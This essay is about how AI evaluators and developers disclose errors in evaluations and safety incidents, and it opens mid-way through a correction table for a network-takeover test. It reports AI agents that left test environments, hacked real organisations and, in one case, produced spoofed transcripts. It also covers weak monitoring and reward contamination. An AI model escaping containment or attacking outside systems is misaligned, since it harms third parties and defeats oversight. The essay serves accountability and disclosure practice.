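| Property assumed | A working route to the flag existed in all 20 attempts. |
| Why Northgate believed it | A security expert reached the flag on 27 February. Nobody repeated the attack during the test. |
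| When it was false | From 4 March, when an automatic software update closed the route. Eight of the 20 attempts started after that. |
| How Northgate found out | On 18 March, the expert's saved attack failed while staff were preparing the network for another model. |
| Results affected | Model A's score of 0 out of 20, published on 12 March. The fault could only make the model look weaker. Scores for two models tested in February stand. |
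| Search for other cases | Staff replayed the attack on stored copies of the network from all 20 attempts, and on six other networks that receive the same updates. Only the eight attempts were affected. |
| Corrected figures | Model A found the flag in one of eight repeat attempts with the same version and limits. Its score is now 1 out of 20, or 5% (95% interval 0.1% to 25%). Northgate withdraws the claim that it cannot take over the network unaided. |
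| Still unknown | Whether the update closed the route for the vendor's other customers. |
| Already informed | The model's developer and the vendor on 19 March, and a government agency that had cited the result on 20 March. |
| Next update | 10 April |

If Northgate had been unable to repeat the eight attempts, it could still have reported 0 successes in 12 attempts. The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate would have risen from 14% to 22%. The notice should also appear at the top of the original result, since old links will still lead there.

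### How METR, AISI and Anthropic reported their errors

METR's results page has a dated log of changes. The entry for 3 March reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". It gives the kind of mistake but not its size or direction, which METR reported in a separate note. If METR had added "which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%" to the entry, readers would have known which way to adjust a figure they had already used.

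Corrections can also miss some copies of a number. In August, an answer further down the same page still gave GPT-5's time horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes. That is close to the estimate from METR's old tasks, but in January METR had published an estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes from its new tasks. The March correction can't explain the difference, because it lowered horizons by 20% at most. Another of METR's warnings, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, is easy to see because it is on the chart itself.

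AISI reported the setup error in its hardest cyber range together with the result it affected, so anyone who read the account learned that both models had started with too much access. But AISI wrote in the title, without qualification, that the models "solve" the range, and a news headline described one of them as blowing through it. If an error could change the main claim, the title should be weaker too, because people who see only a headline won't learn about an error described in the text.

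The placement of a disclosure also matters in a long report. In its 186-page August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on some traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the disclosure was in the fourth section and that most coverage led with a different risk. Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk because of the gap, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The fault was in a safeguard, not an evaluation, but the published rating had depended on the filters being on. A report should list any revised rating at the front, with the old value beside the new one.

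Anthropic's July report on the internet-access incidents was clearer about what had happened. Anthropic gave the number of runs it searched, the dates on which it found the incidents and notified the victims, and several checks that both it and its partner could have made. The report covered the harm but not the effect on the evaluations' results. In any run with an open connection, Claude might have downloaded a tool or looked up a solution, which would make its score a poor measure of what it could do offline. A developer in this position needs to publish an incident report, along with either a correction or a statement that it checked the scores and found no effect.

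### Speed and preliminary interpretations

Anthropic published its July report a week after it began the search. The speed helped because two of the victims hadn't noticed the intrusions, and other developers could start looking for similar faults in their own environments. But the search was incomplete and the explanation was partly wrong. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) repeated the count of three the next day, and many people who read such stories will never have heard of the fourth incident.

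A report that takes longer to prepare can still get details wrong. In its September report, Anthropic first wrote that the malicious package had been on PyPI for about 90 minutes. On 10 September it corrected this to less than an hour, closer to the "roughly one hour" in the July report. In the same correction, Anthropic wrote that the internal research model had broken into one neighbouring system rather than several.

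An evaluator can avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by first reporting what the model did and later explaining why. Victims need to know which systems the model reached, when, and what it took, and the evaluator can usually establish this from logs within days. The model's reasons are harder to establish, but victims can change stolen passwords without knowing them. Anthropic could have published its July timeline without explaining the models' motives.

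The July report contained general warnings. Anthropic described the report as its "current understanding" and was cautious about comparing three models from three incidents. But it also stated as fact that "Claude believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". Readers couldn't tell from the warning at the top that this sentence was an inference from the models' written reasoning.

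A month later, Anthropic made it much clearer which of its claims were interpretation. It called the investigation preliminary and wrote that the models "may have interpreted" the evidence in a way that let them keep their belief. It listed what it had not yet established, including whether the models had worked out that the internet was real and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. It named the methods it was using to find out, such as resampling. These details showed readers what might change the conclusion.

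Four statements are enough to mark an interpretation as preliminary: what the evaluator observed, what the evaluator thinks it means, what else could explain it, and which test would decide between the explanations. For the July incidents, they might have been:

1. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated.
2. It may have attacked real systems because it believed this.
3. It may instead have adopted whatever belief allowed it to continue.
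4. Anthropic will replay the run with stronger signs that the internet is real, and publish the result.

If the interpretation later changes, the evaluator should say which sentence it is withdrawing. Anthropic did this in September, when it restated its July claim about the models' beliefs and then withdrew it. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

### Who needs a direct message

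People harmed by a failure need a private message before publication, because they may not realise that a public notice concerns them. The message should include enough technical detail for them to find the intrusion in their own records. Three days before its public report, Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations it knew about at the time. It also gave the PyPI team indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that defenders can search for.

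The partner that built the environment should hear about the failure at the same time, since it may be the only one that knows who else uses the same configuration. Irregular, the partner in Anthropic's case, also conducted its own investigation. Other users of the environment should be told next. Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to review their past runs, but a vendor with a customer list can write to each customer.

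A public bug report isn't enough either. Other developers had already reported the side effect in τ-bench's grading function, but it still inflated the scores in Chen's new harness. Benchmark maintainers can reach more users by making the software print a warning when someone runs an affected version.

The evaluator also has to tell the people who relied on the result, such as a developer that released a model because of it, a government body that cited it, or the owners of a leaderboard that copied it. An assumption register shows which results are affected, but the evaluator also needs a record of who received them. The message can be very short, like the notice to METR about a possible bug in its test version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

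Whoever reports a failure can easily overlook people inside their own organisation. OpenAI's leaders dealt with the July outage of its package server without knowing what another team had seen on the server in May. An internal message to everyone responsible for the server might have stopped the evaluations from resuming.

### METR's October review and what it could not see

Readers can't check most of what a company writes about its own failures, so an outside reviewer may have to check it for them. The review's value depends on what the reviewer saw and what the company could remove from it.

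METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report, for example, came with a statement of these terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report and couldn't compare its claims with transcripts, training records or staff recollections. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

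Even with this limited access, they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers stated that Anthropic's feedback had not changed their conclusions. The veto still limits how much readers can learn from a set of such reviews, because a company could block the unfavourable ones and readers couldn't tell how many were missing.

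METR has also dealt with reports that change during a review. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the company claimed before outsiders criticised it. For the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR recommended the review of the version it first received.

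### Embedded assessors and redacted evidence

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Its criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated.

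The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

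The first results showed that a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

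METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent removal, since readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgment. In its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR made the stronger statement that, except where the text noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

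In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An accurate claim can still mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. When a figure is this close to a threshold, a notice should give the estimate and its uncertainty, not only which side of the threshold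 it falls on.

### When the decisive number is secret

Sometimes a company withholds a number that the conclusion depends on. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally read some models' reasoning in training, but not how much reinforcement learning those models had received. Redwood Research called this the most important fact missing from the disclosure, because a very weak effect on the rewards could still matter if the training was long enough.

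Redwood Research suggested a ratio that OpenAI could have published without revealing the amount of training. It is the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If the average difference were 0.001 points and the standard deviation were 1 point, the ratio would be 0.001. This would show how strongly the error influenced each run, but not its cumulative effect over training.

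A report can use a comparison to put a limit on a secret number without revealing it, as OpenAI did when it compared the size of its experiments with that of the affected training. Another option is to show the number to a reviewer, who then publishes only whether the conclusion still holds.

Reviewers' questions can also show that a company could have published some of the missing information. Redwood Research at first struggled to judge several of OpenAI's main claims. After Redwood asked about them, OpenAI revised the post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions. Companies should therefore show a draft to a critical outsider before publishing it, even if the deadline leaves only a day for comments.

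### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly concern harm, but a false assumption can make a result wrong without harming anyone. METR's regularisation mistake, for example, changed published figures but hurt nobody. In July, AISI's agents acted against real people even though their internet access was intentional. An evaluator should therefore ask separately whether anyone was or could have been harmed, and whether a published claim is now wrong.

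The main reporting duties fall on developers of the most capable models, and not on outside evaluators or benchmark maintainers:

| Law or code | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
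| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

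The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. After the initial report, signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule suits a case like Anthropic's, where the basic facts were clear within days but the explanation took weeks.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

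Anthropic's incidents probably fell outside this definition. Nobody reported a death or injury, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions or evade oversight. OpenAI's case comes closer to meeting it, because its agents broke through a barrier and some of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. It is debatable whether that amounts to a materially greater catastrophic risk.

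None of these incident rules requires a developer to report an incorrect benchmark score, but other rules might. The EU code requires signatories to update the risk report they give the Commission's AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for accepting a risk no longer holds. One example the code gives is a development that undermines the external validity of an evaluation or shows that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. A grading bug that had kept a model's score below a danger threshold would fit this description well, but one that moved a model up two places on a leaderboard would not.

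SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A claim based on an honest mistake in an evaluation would normally fall under the exception, but a developer that repeated the claim after finding the mistake would have a much weaker defence. When developers redact documents SB 53 requires them to publish, they must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

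### The European Commission's planned investigations

The EU's rules may soon have their first major test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

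A central legal question is whether the AI Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. But under the same article, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies intended to test their models in isolation, and the models reached real systems anyway. The Commission would have to decide which of these facts determines whether the exclusion applies.

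Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July. If the code's five-day deadline applied to them, an initial report to the AI Office would have been due by 29 July, a day before the public report.

### The advantage of not looking

Anthropic and OpenAI face these investigations after publishing accounts of what their models had done. A company that had never searched its transcripts would have nothing to publish, so the press and regulators would have nothing to look into. The reporting deadlines don't remove this advantage, because they start when a developer discovers an incident or becomes aware of it.

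Suppose one company has 10 serious faults in its evaluations and finds 60% of them, while another has 30 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports six faults and the second reports three. The second company looks more careful, although it has three times as many faults and hasn't found 27 of them. Something similar happened when Redwood Research compared Anthropic unfavourably with OpenAI over accidental scoring, before OpenAI disclosed the same kind of mistake.

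Readers can reduce this unfairness by judging a company on how it searched as well as on what it found. The EU Act partly requires a search, since developers must track serious incidents as well as report them. The code suggests sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. None of these would have revealed Anthropic's intrusions, which even the victims had not noticed. A useful duty to search would therefore have to cover a developer's own transcripts and network logs.

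Not every disclosure should count in a company's favor. A developer could publish minor failures to build trust and leave out a serious one, and thezvi raised this possibility about Anthropic's August report. Openness is evidence about a company's honesty, but a break-in does the same damage whether or not the company reports it. Outside reviewers can help detect selective disclosure if they can choose which records to examine, as METR can under its agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

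Evaluators can also publish searches that find nothing, which lets a careful organisation show the work it did. METR did this with its initial scan in August, in a note above an article about attacks on its own systems. METR wrote that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which rightly marked the finding as preliminary. To judge how reassuring the finding is, readers would also need to know how many runs METR scanned, which signs of hacking it looked for, and whether the scan could detect a planted case.
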